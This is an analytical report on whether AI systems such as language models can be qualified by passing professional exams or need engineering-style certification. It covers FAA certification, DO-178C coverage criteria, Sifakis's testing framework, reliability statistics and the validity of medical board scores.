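# Certifying AI systems by rigorous testing or qualifying them by examination

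## Testing a product and examining a person

Authorities have two established ways of deciding whether the public can rely on a product or person that might do harm. A competent body certifies a product by formally finding that it meets stated requirements, based on tests, analysis and records of how the manufacturer built it. People mostly qualify for a profession by examination, in which an authority accepts candidates as competent because they passed questions or tasks chosen to represent the work. Passing usually counts towards a licence, which permits work that the law otherwise forbids.

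AI systems have features of both products and exam candidates. A large language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply) is a manufactured product, yet it can sit a professional exam. Since 2023, such models have reached passing scores on exams that people must pass to practise medicine or law. But nobody would certify a flight controller, the computer that moves an aircraft's control surfaces, with a written exam. It is unclear whether a model's score can be read as a person's would be, and whether an exam can do for an AI system what certification does for other products.

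The idea of qualifying an AI system by examination is older than language models. In the 2010s, some writers on self-driving cars proposed that a car should take a driving test and earn a licence. *Evaluating AI Vocational Skills Through Professional Testing* (2023) reported results for two OpenAI models on many industry exams. On the foundation exam for software testers, GPT-3 scored 25% and GPT-3.5 scored 50%. The pass mark for that family of exams is 65%, according to *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026).

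Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on proving systems correct, has contrasted the two methods most directly, first in *Testing System Intelligence* (2023) and again in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (September 2026). In the later paper he supposes that one AI system passes the ordinary driving test and another passes final medical exams. He says neither result would justify letting the system drive or practise medicine.

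### What a licence consists of

A medical licence in the United States requires much more than passing an exam. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) describes a licence as permission that a government agency grants once a candidate has met its requirements, which usually concern education, supervised experience, and one or more exams.

According to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Licensure*, every state medical board requires doctors to have a medical degree and at least one year of postgraduate training, normally in a hospital residency, and some require two or three years. Most boards give doctors in training a permit that covers only supervised work. Doctors take the licensing exam in several parts over these years. Many boards limit the number of attempts, and a candidate who reaches the limit must often complete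 further training before trying again.

Boards also look into the person. Applicants disclose health problems, malpractice judgments and criminal convictions; many boards run criminal background checks, and staff search a data bank of past disciplinary actions. Doctors must then renew their licence, usually every one or two years, and in nearly all states they must show continuing medical education. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2013) lists revocation or restriction of the licence, remediation and fines among the sanctions for doctors who fail to maintain competence or proper conduct.

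Margolis and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether candidates who already have a degree should also have to take an exam. Staff of training programmes often argue that graduation from an accredited programme should be enough. Their critics answer that someone independent should check, because schools have reasons to keep weak students, including tuition fees. On that view, the exam is a cross-check on years of other evidence.

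The exam was designed to keep out the incompetent, so a pass should indicate only that a candidate meets a minimum standard of competence. Margolis and colleagues state explicitly that the scores are not designed to predict who will do the job well. When a model outscores most human candidates, its high mark is therefore weak evidence that it would make a better doctor than they would.

From here on, this report uses "certification" in its engineering sense, which is the relevant one for AI systems. For people, the word generally means a usually voluntary credential for specialised practice beyond the basic licence, such as a plastic surgeon's board certification.

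### What certification consists of

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees both people and machines in American civil aviation. An FAA overview lists certifying pilots, mechanics and dispatchers alongside approving aircraft designs. The procedure for the machines looks quite different from an exam.

Product certification starts from a written specification. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes the process for aircraft. After the opening paperwork, the agency sets a "certification basis", the rules that the particular design must meet, and adds special conditions if a novel feature requires them. The manufacturer then drafts a certification plan for each regulation, naming the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that will show compliance, and the agency evaluates the plans to decide what it will accept. Later, inspectors check the prototypes and pilots fly them. A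 type certificate approves the design. For mass production, the manufacturer needs a separate production certificate, which requires it to show that its factory can consistently build aircraft that match the approved design.

Engineers also carry out hazard analysis, in which they look for ways the product could hurt someone. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) defines a system safety assessment as a structured process for identifying the risks in a design and showing that the systems meet safety requirements. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives guidance on these assessments, in which engineers consider what would happen if a function failed, classify the failures from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", and match the depth of the analysis to the class.

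The classification also determines how strictly a manufacturer has to develop its software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises an industry standard, DO-178C, as one acceptable way to show that flight software complies with the rules. The standard sets objectives for planning, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance, and describes the evidence needed to show that the developer met them. A program without those records would not satisfy the standard, even if it passed every test. A manufacturer that modifies approved software has to analyse what the change affects and carry out any verification the analysis shows is needed.

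At the end of certification, federal rules require the FAA to find that the design meets the requirements or compensates for any gap with an equivalent level of safety. The FAA must also find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. This second finding covers the whole aircraft and goes well beyond what test pilots observed in flight.

The agency's work continues after certification, and it issues an airworthiness directive to correct any unsafe condition that turns up in service. Citing the agency's priorities as of 1998, the National Academies reported that the agency's certification branch ranked this continuing work above certification. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concluded in 2006 that the assessment of risks to safety-critical systems must continue throughout an airplane's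 life and take account of service history and new knowledge.

Certification, like examination, is still fallible. The FAA says it spent about five years certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, finishing in March 2017, and that its experts tested the flight-control system in the air, including software called MCAS. Two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Certification does, however, leave a written trail of requirements, hazard analyses and test results that investigators can search for the step that went wrong.

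### Verification and testing

How can engineers support a claim about everything a system might do? Here the difference between testing and verification becomes important.

Testing a system means running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. A test case is one input or one sequence of inputs, and the oracle is the person or program that decides whether the output is correct. For a flight controller, a test case might be two minutes of sensor readings with a gust in the middle, and the oracle might be a program that checks whether the nose stayed within permitted angles. In an exam, the test case is a question and the oracle is the answer key or the examiner. Coverage is how much of the system's relevant behaviour or structure the test cases exercise. For ordinary software, engineers often measure it as the share of lines or branches of code that the tests run.

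Verification instead works on a model, a mathematical description of how the system behaves. Engineers can use the model to prove statements about all of its behaviours, for example that every state it can reach is safe. A test can refute such a statement by producing one bad run, but testing can establish it only if the testers can try everything. Sifakis notes that without a model this is possible only for a system with no memory and a finite set of inputs. A simple circuit with 20 binary inputs has 2^20 input patterns, about a million, and a machine can run through them all. If the circuit has memory, the test cases become sequences of any length, which nobody can exhaust. Verification also has a weakness, because the proof concerns the model, and the model may not match the device. This is one reason aircraft makers still fly the aircraft after doing the analysis.

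Black-box testing is testing with access only to inputs and outputs, without a usable model of the inside. Sifakis holds that this is currently the only way to test neural networks, the kind of program behind language models. Developers can read the numbers inside a network, and he grants that one could in theory derive a model of its behaviour from them, but the networks are too complex for this to work in practice.

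His 2023 paper compares testing a flight controller with testing ChatGPT. Engineers use a mathematical model of the flight controller to help choose tests, and a program analyses the runs. He calls the resulting evidence conclusive. For ChatGPT, he finds no known method of sampling natural language and no judge except a human using subjective criteria, so he lists the result as "No objective evidence".

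That verdict is too harsh for at least some questions. Sifakis himself conceded in 2026 that people can unambiguously check a factual answer, such as the name of a capital city, and every question on a multiple-choice exam has a fixed answer key. An exam gets a clear oracle by leaving out everything that lacks an agreed answer, so somebody has to show that the remaining questions still represent the job.

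### The argument from an exam pass

A human candidate is a black box too. No examiner has a model of everything a young doctor might do, and a few hundred questions cover very little of medicine. If a thin sample of observed behaviour were never enough, exams for people would be in as much trouble as exams for machines. People who trust the human exam must therefore be relying on something besides the score. Their argument seems to need four premises:

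1. The questions stand for the work.
2. Success carries over to equivalent and easier cases.
3. The candidate examined is the one that will practise, and it answered honestly.
4. The authority can presume judgement, respect for norms and accountability.

If all four hold, a pass is good evidence that the candidate is fit to practise. If any of them does not hold, the authority has learned little more than how the candidate did on those questions.

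For people, each premise has some support beyond the exam itself. Exam boards try to support the first by studying the job before they write questions. Margolis and colleagues mention a national survey for the American bar exam in which respondents named more than 25 areas of practice, which gives an idea of how much one exam has to represent.

The second assumption is rarely stated because it seems obvious with people. An examiner who has watched a learner merge safely into heavy traffic does not ask to see it again on an empty road. Sifakis states the assumption as part of what he means by rationality: logically equivalent problems get similar solutions, and whoever passes at one level of competence would pass at a lower one.

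The third premise is easy to establish for a human candidate. Once the invigilators have dealt with impostors and cheats, the person who took the exam is the same person who later works on the ward. A software supplier, however, can replace its product overnight, which is why the aviation rules on modified software exist.

Sifakis's own case relies most on the fourth. Examiners assume that a human driver has a mental model of the world, understands the rules, is aware of what other drivers intend, and can make ethical judgements in unforeseen situations. He argues that we also trust people because they are liable for what they do and the law can punish them. He asserts that an AI system that passes the same test has none of the driver's four attributes. His reasoning supports the slightly weaker claim that the system cannot be shown to have them. He also holds that observers cannot infer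 such properties from behaviour and that current systems give no access to their knowledge, which would make it as hard to prove the properties absent as to prove them present. A licensing authority may not need the stronger claim, though, if the applicant bears the burden of proof.

For doctors, the other licensing requirements support these premises. Supervised training exposes candidates to cases that no exam contains, and background checks and the threat of revocation address conduct. A language model that passes the same exam has not completed a residency and has no licence to lose. It also lacks the hazard analysis and development records of a certified product, unless its developer supplies them separately.

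The four premises can fail independently, so each is considered in turn below, after an explanation of what rigorous testing requires of any system.

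## What rigorous testing requires and how much it can show

An exam is a kind of test, so whatever limits testing in general also limits exams. In 2023 Sifakis set out what he thinks a rigorous test needs, whether of a circuit, a vaccine or a chatbot. The framework is fairly abstract, but it is useful in practice because testers who have to name every part of a test notice when one is missing.

### The parts of a test

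Sifakis writes the behaviour of a system S as y = C[S](x), where x is the input and y is the output. C is the test context, meaning everything around the system that determines what reaches it and what the tester can observe. For a program that recommends drug doses, x is a patient's age, weight and kidney function, and y is a dose. C might include the form on which a nurse types the patient's details, so the same program behind a different form is, strictly speaking, a different thing to test.

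The success criterion, P(x, y), is a true-or-false statement about an input x and an output y. Here it could be "the dose is within the range the hospital's drug guide allows for this patient". P can refer only to things the tester observes, so "the answer arrived within two seconds" is an acceptable criterion, but "the program understood the patient's condition" is not.

A test case generator picks the inputs, and the oracle evaluates P for each input and its output. The claim "S satisfies P" means that P is true for every possible input, including those the generator never picked. Testers can almost never run every input, so Sifakis adds two functions to measure how much a limited set of test cases can show.

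The efficiency function, eff(T), measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much of the relevant behaviour a set of test cases T explores. The score function, sc(T, R), uses the test cases and the resulting runs R to measure how likely the system is to meet P. For conventional software, eff is usually coverage, either of the code or of essential functions such as braking or sending a message, and the score is typically the success rate at that coverage. In an exam, eff would be how well the question paper samples the work, and sc would be the candidate's mark.

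Sifakis then sets minimal requirements for the two functions:

- Monotonicity: adding test cases to a set never lowers its efficiency.
- Consistency: if P cannot distinguish two test cases, they have the same efficiency.
- Reproducibility: equally efficient test sets give similar scores.

He regards reproducibility as the condition for objectivity, because it makes the outcome independent of which test set somebody chose. Monotonicity and consistency require little by themselves, since a tester could satisfy both by declaring that every test set has an efficiency of 1. Reproducibility rules this out, because an easy set and a hard set would then have to produce similar scores.

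Reproducibility is a demanding requirement that ordinary code coverage does not meet. Suppose a program has two halves of equal length and a bug in the second half. One test set runs only the first half and another runs only the second. Both have 50% coverage, but the program passes every test in the first set, while the second set finds the bug. Even two sets with full line coverage can give different results, because a line of code may work for some values and fail for others. So when AI systems fall short of the framework, they fail to meet an ideal that conventional software testing only approximates.

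### Equivalent cases and adversarial examples

Testers save effort by running only one case from each group they treat as equivalent. Sifakis defines two test cases as equivalent for P if both get the same verdict under P. Taken literally, this definition sorts all cases into two classes, passes and failures, if the system always gives the same answer to the same input. A tester would have to know the results beforehand to use it. In practice, people judge equivalence from the inputs, for example by deciding that two patients who differ only in name should get the same dose.

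This matters for one of his arguments against neural networks, which uses adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but that the network gets wrong. For example, an image classifier might label a photo of a cat as a dog after a few pixels are changed. Sifakis argues that the oracle cannot distinguish the original photo from the altered one, so the two are equivalent and equally efficient, yet they produce different scores, which contradicts his requirements.

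This doesn't follow from his own definition. P is true for the original photo and false for the altered one, so the photos get different verdicts and are not equivalent. The contradiction appears only if equivalence depends on how the inputs look to the oracle. In that case, consistency gives the two photos the same efficiency, and reproducibility fails because their scores differ.

The argument works with that repair, and Sifakis needs the repaired definition anyway, because it is the only version a tester can apply before running the tests. A tester who tries one cat photo therefore cannot assume that the result holds for every photo that looks the same. Sifakis accepts that testers could relax the requirement if somebody found adequate statistical criteria for what causes adversarial examples and what makes them more common.

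Metamorphic testing uses the same idea to look for faults. The tester changes an input in a way that should leave the answer unchanged, or change it in a known way, and compares the outputs. For example, the dosing program should recommend the same dose when the patient's name changes from Smith to Jones. The tester doesn't need to know the right dose, so the method can be used where no answer key exists. If the outputs don't match as expected, at least one is usually wrong, but a pass is much less informative because a program that recommends ten times the right dose to everybody would also pass.

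### Six systems, from the planets to ChatGPT

Sifakis applies the framework to six systems and asks what kind of evidence testing can give for each.

| System | Property under test | How testers choose cases | Oracle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | Newton's theory | Coverage based on a mathematical model | Measurements | Conclusive |
| Flight controller | Safety properties | Coverage based on a mathematical model | Automated analysis of runs | Conclusive |
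| Human population | Response to a treatment, such as a vaccine | Statistical design of clinical trials | Expert analysis of clinical data | Statistical |
| Image classifier | Labelling pictures as cats or dogs | Open question | Human with unambiguous criteria | Perhaps statistical |
| Simulated self-driving system | Formal properties, such as traffic rules | Open question | Automated analysis of runs | Perhaps statistical |
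| ChatGPT | Relation of answers to questions in natural language | Open question | Human with subjective criteria | No objective evidence |

"Conclusive" overstates the evidence in the top two rows. By Sifakis's own account, passing the tests indicates only a certain degree of validity for a safety property. The solar system is also a poor example, because nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and the error turned out to be in the theory. The mathematical model does make the evidence for the flight controller much stronger, because engineers can use it to reason from the runs they observed to runs they never tried.

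The vaccine is the most instructive case for exams. Nobody has a detailed model of how each human body will respond, so the trial is close to black-box testing. Regulators still get good evidence from it because statisticians know how to divide a population into classes and sample each class in proportion to its importance. A lack of insight into the mechanism therefore doesn't by itself rule out rigorous testing. Image classifiers and simulated cars also have good oracles, but they lack the sampling method, because nobody knows the right proportions for "all images" or which set of road scenarios adequately covers real driving. According to Sifakis, ChatGPT lacks both the sampling method and the oracle.

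In 2026 Sifakis recast part of this as a distinction between technical and non-technical systems. In a technical system, the inputs and outputs belong to mathematical domains, and a predicate determines which outputs are correct. His examples are chess programs and autopilots. A non-technical system has sensory or linguistic inputs and outputs that someone must interpret before judging. Even "What is the capital of France?" counts as non-technical, because no formal rule leads from the question to "Paris". He concludes that test results for language models are necessarily subjective, except on the factual questions where he concedes otherwise.

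The distinction seems to fit properties better than systems. Sifakis's main example of a technical system is the self-driving car, which normally takes in camera images. The car qualifies as technical only because the property he wants to test, such as avoiding a collision, concerns positions and speeds that a simulator records as numbers. By the same reasoning, a language model can be a technical system for some tasks. If it writes a program to sort lists, a computer can run that program on a million lists and check every result. If it writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker will test each step against the rules of logic and accept or reject the proof without relying on human judgment.

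Sifakis allowed for such cases in 2023. He wrote that nobody can specify the property unambiguously for language models "unless the language is restricted to subsets rooted in rigorous semantics", though his table omits this exception. Programming languages and formal proofs are such subsets, so tasks of this kind are exceptions to his verdict, as are questions with a fixed answer key.

Even with mechanical checking, the tester has to decide which programs or theorems to ask for, and no sampling theory exists for those either. A valid proof can also be useless if the formal statement it proves is not what the user had in mind. But a user who can check every output has little need for a reliable system, since they can discard the bad proofs. Medicine has no such checker for a diagnosis, at least not when the patient needs one.

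### Replacing one system with another

Authorities often want to know whether a machine can take over from a person, which is a narrower question than whether it satisfies P everywhere. Sifakis proposes a "replacement test" for this purpose, as a generalisation of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. System S1 can replace system S2 on a task if S1 succeeds on every case on which S2 succeeds. In symbols, for every test case t:

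P(t, C[S2](t)) ⇒ P(t, C[S1](t))

Suppose a radiologist misreads 10 of 1,000 X-rays, and a machine misreads only 2, both of which the radiologist read correctly. The machine's error rate is 0.2%, compared with the radiologist's 1%, but it fails the replacement test because of those 2 errors. The radiologist cannot replace the machine either, because the machine read all 10 of the radiologist's misread X-rays correctly. A second machine that misreads 9 of those 10 and nothing else would pass as a replacement for the radiologist, although it makes more than four times as many mistakes as the first machine.

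A health ministry that wants to minimise the number of errors would understandably choose the first machine. There is still a case for the stricter test, because hospitals have arranged their work around the mistakes that people tend to make. Colleagues know which fractures a tired radiologist overlooks and check for them, but nobody is watching for a mistake that no radiologist would make. The two new errors could also be much more serious than the ten old ones, although an authority could deal with that directly by counting severe errors separately.

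The replacement test is probably too strict as a rule for granting licences. Even two competent doctors will fail on different cases, so a hospital that applied the test consistently could hardly ever replace anybody. The test is also too lax in one way, because anything can replace a system that always fails. And it treats the result on each case as fixed, though a person may misread an X-ray one day and read it correctly the next. Its useful part is the attention to new failures, which exam marks don't show. To find them, a tester needs both candidates' results on each of the same cases.

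Sifakis also warns that a machine with no ability could pass a test made up of a finite list of questions by storing every question with its answer. This is one reason the statistics of testing assume that the tester draws fresh cases from the work the system will do.

### What a flawless run shows

Suppose that a system fails each case with the same probability p, and that the cases are independent. The probability of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, look for the value of p at which a flawless run would happen only 5% of the time:

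(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

A candidate that answers 200 questions without a mistake has therefore shown, at this level of confidence, a failure rate below about 1.5%, or 3 patients in every 200. If its true rate were higher, it would have had less than a one in twenty chance of a perfect score. The same bound applies to the replacement test. If a machine succeeds wherever the radiologist did on 1,000 sampled X-rays, up to 0.3% of all X-rays may still be ones that the radiologist reads correctly and the machine does not.

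Safety-critical tasks require much lower failure rates, on the order of 10^-8 failures per hour according to Sifakis. With hours in place of questions, the tester needs about 3 × 10^8 hours without a failure, which would take a single copy about 34,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 34 years.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission, which has a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. Engineers testing one copy should expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for it to fail. With 10,000 copies, they should expect to wait about 114 years for the first failure.

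Such strict requirements make sense because a large fleet accumulates many flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at a rate of 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, and each adds its own risk.

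#### Does faster testing help?

A language model can answer questions much faster than an aircraft can accumulate flying hours. Butler and Finelli recognised an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives one input a day in service and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, reaching their target would take only about 1.3 years of testing. An AI system that gives occasional advice seems fairly similar, and developers can run thousands of copies at once.

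The difficulty then lies in the oracle, the means of judging whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli note that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it. To support an error rate of one in a million, a tester needs 3 million correct answers. If a doctor marks one a minute, the marking takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The doctor would also have to make fewer than one error per million answers, and no doctor is that accurate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) likewise observed of software in general that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle had become more important than the number of runs.

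Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem either. Faults that cause frequent failures get repaired early, and the rarer ones that remain take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model of this process to data from one experimental program and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target reliability. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each repair can also introduce a new fault. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule that out except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. A developer who adjusts a model after every failed exam therefore cannot simply add up the model's successes across versions.

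#### Where confidence comes from

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to put the problem in terms of belief. Imagine an observer who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and watches it run for t0 hours without a failure. The probability that it will survive a further t hours is then

t0 / (t0 + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer should give even odds that it will last another 1,000. To give even odds on a million hours after the same test, the observer would essentially have had to believe in the million hours before testing began. Testing hardly changes anybody's mind about reliability this high, so the confidence has to come from other evidence or prior belief.

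A perfect score on a 200-question exam supports the same 1.5% upper bound on the error rate for a young doctor as for an AI model. The medical board is more confident in the doctor because of the other licensing requirements and long experience with other doctors. An examiner has much less additional evidence of this kind for a new AI model.

#### Bad samples and generous pass marks

The figure of 3/n is the best case, because it applies only when the cases are representative and independent and the candidate makes no mistakes.

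Unrepresentative test cases weaken the result most, because the bound applies only to the kind of work from which the tester drew the questions. If the exam leaves out a type of case that makes up 5% of the job, a system can answer all 200 questions correctly and still fail every one of those cases, so the bound on its overall failure rate rises from 1.5% to about 6.4%. Adding more questions of the same kind cannot bring the bound below 5%. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that engineers did not know how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another.

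Dependent cases make the sample smaller than it looks. If the 200 questions are 20 scenarios with ten slight variations each, and the system always succeeds or fails on all ten variations of a scenario together, the tester has only 20 independent observations and the bound is about 14%.

Most exams also allow mistakes. One wrong answer in 200 raises the 95% bound from 1.5% to about 2.4%, which is tolerable. But at the 65% pass mark of the software testers' exams, a candidate could get 70 of 200 questions wrong and still pass, and the bound for that candidate is about 41%. An authority that learns only that a candidate passed can conclude no more than this. It also cannot tell whether the wrong answers concerned trivial points or fatal ones, unless the exam treats some errors as automatic failures.

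### How aviation certifies software that nobody can test enough

Aviation authorities want failure rates far lower than testing can demonstrate, so they rely on other kinds of evidence to certify flight software. Besides development records, the flight-software standard DO-178C requires a traceable chain from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. It also requires structural coverage, to a depth that depends on the software's level, which runs from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (a failure would not affect safety).

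At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the program come out both true and false. Level A adds "modified condition/decision coverage", which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

For example, a program might allow reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the throttle is at idle. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second. A decision that combines ten conditions in this way needs 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

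Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests ran. If some code never ran, either the tests are incomplete, a requirement is missing, or the program contains code that no requirement calls for. This measurement, called coverage analysis, can therefore reveal a problem that none of the tests triggered.

None of this produces a failure rate. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini summed up DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, settling for "some other, insufficient method of certification". They acknowledge that some people called this a caricature. They object mainly to the lack of evidence that the practices work, and less to the practices themselves. For instance, nobody collects figures on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

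A good record with a development method doesn't establish that the next project will meet its target either. If a method has succeeded in n projects out of n, and the observer knew nothing beforehand about its chance of success, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2) (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that the next project misses its target. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody knows how to measure that resemblance for software.

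Other engineers have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. They argue that because nobody can demonstrate 10^-9, it is right to certify without demonstrating it. Standards also differ on how much weight to give statistics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at its strictest level, while acknowledging how hard it is to show very high reliability that way.

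*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. That seems a fair description of certification under DO-178C, where the evidence supports a judgement that serious design faults are unlikely, and the authority accepts that judgement in place of a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made the related suggestion that good practice is evidence about the probability that a program contains no faults at all.

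### Why the method fits neural networks badly

A tester learns almost nothing about a neural network from structural coverage. The code that runs a typical network is mostly a short routine of multiplications and additions, repeated many times. A single input can run nearly all of it, so the tester may get close to full statement coverage with one test and still not know how the network will behave on other inputs. That behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training.

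Traceability fails for the same reason. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, contrasts conventional software with machine learning. In conventional software, people write a design that others can read and audit, and they can trace the source code to functional requirements. In machine learning, a machine develops the low-level design from data, and engineers cannot trace it directly to what the system is for, because no requirement corresponds to a particular number in the network.

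High accuracy is not enough to certify a model. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, July 2026) explains that engineers also have to establish the model's limits, including how it behaves in rare weather, with incomplete sensor data or during unusual equipment failures. Training data are likely to be thinnest for those conditions.

Testing the hardest situations and assuming that the system will handle the rest is one alternative to structural coverage, but it does not transfer well to software. Engineers in other fields often test this way, for example by loading a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry. Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 that this works for a bridge because it responds smoothly to an identifiable stress, whereas software tends to fail on specific and non-obvious combinations of events. Sifakis makes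 the same objection for AI systems, citing simulations in which autopilots handled a difficult scenario but failed an easier one.

### Standards for testing AI in late 2026

Aviation has gone furthest in trying to adapt its rules to AI, but it has not finished. SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. It began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which examines how and why engineers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI. The committee is now writing a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, intended to fill the gaps.

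The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 is cautious and covers only models that learned from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. Developers still have to do a hazard assessment, and they cannot use the document if the result is stricter than Level C. This excludes a flight controller whose failure could be catastrophic. The draft also excludes systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. That would exclude most current chatbots.

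Within these limits, the draft replaces some of the missing traceability with requirements on data quality, performance and the learning process. It treats safety largely as a matter of meeting performance thresholds. This is sensible, but it brings back the statistical problem, because evidence that a system meets a threshold is only as good as the sample it was tested on. Restricting the method to Level C at least avoids required rates that no sample is large enough to verify.

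The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The page also listed a June 2027 target for supporting material, including a study of reinforcement learning.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is meanwhile working on binding rules. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026), the agency published its first proposal in November 2025, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded by September. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June EASA also extended its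 concept paper, which sets out its thinking ahead of the rules, to reinforcement learning and to systems it calls advanced automation, where the human user may not be present during the operation.

Individual projects have progressed alongside the rules. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that, according to EASA's AI programme manager, the agency might in early 2026 certify an AI system that detects nearby air traffic, with continuous safety assessment once it was in service. This perception task is narrow and has fairly clear right answers, since another aircraft is either there or it isn't.

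Outside aviation, the standards are more general. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, before putting the system on the market. Harmonised standards make this easier, because a provider who follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

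The first of these standards arrived only in late 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the European Commission has published the reference to EN 18286:2026, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. Compliance with this standard, like compliance with much of DO-178C, is evidence about the provider's process, but the standard lacks the coverage criteria that DO-178C uses to assess the product itself. A provider could have an excellent quality management system and still have no sound basis for deciding which questions to ask its model, or how many.

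## Whether exam questions stand for the work

An exam mark describes how a candidate answered some questions, but a licensing authority wants to know how the candidate will treat patients or represent clients. Exam validity is the degree to which evidence supports the move from one to the other. The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed treating that move as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own support:

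- Scoring: the mark reflects how good the answers were.
- Generalisation: the candidate would get a similar mark on a different set of questions about the same material.
- Extrapolation: candidates who do well on such questions also do well at the work.
- Decision: the pass mark separates people who are fit to practise from people who are not.

If any step in the chain fails, the conclusion is unsupported. A driving theory test can have perfect marking and thousands of questions in reserve, but it fails at the extrapolation step because candidates don't have to steer a car.

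Exam boards can support the scoring and generalisation steps on their own, by training their markers and asking plenty of questions. Extrapolation is harder because it requires data on how candidates later perform at work, and those who fail don't get the job. Researchers therefore have performance data only for the higher scorers, which makes an exam look less predictive than it is. If scores and later performance are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 across all candidates, the correlation among the top-scoring half is only about 0.33.

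### Doctors' scores and their patients' survival

Some of the best evidence that an exam can predict good work comes from American hospitals. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, who are doctors that look after patients on the wards. The data included 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, and each doctor's score on the internal medicine board exam, which doctors take after residency to become certified. The study compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for the patients' characteristics and the doctors' years of experience.

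Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). Overall, 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so the difference is roughly 3 deaths per 1,000 patients. At 30 days the difference was still about 3 per 1,000. The top scorers' patients were also 9.3% less likely to be back in hospital within a week, but that difference was gone by 30 days.

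Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors at the end of residency predicted none of these outcomes, even when the rating was specifically for medical knowledge. Supervisors were apparently worse than the exam at telling the stronger doctors from the weaker ones. This doesn't mean that residency is useless, since every doctor in the study had completed one.

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) sets the exam and employs the study's lead author. In ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), a co-author from Harvard says the results confirm that the exams measure knowledge that directly improves outcomes. The study can't establish this, because scores may predict patients' survival partly by reflecting doctors' conscientiousness. A conscientious doctor probably studies harder for the exam and also checks patients' test results more carefully.

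A hospital choosing between two doctors doesn't need to care which explanation is right, because it gets the knowledge and the habits together. The distinction matters a lot for a language model, because it can have the knowledge without any of the habits that usually come with it in people.

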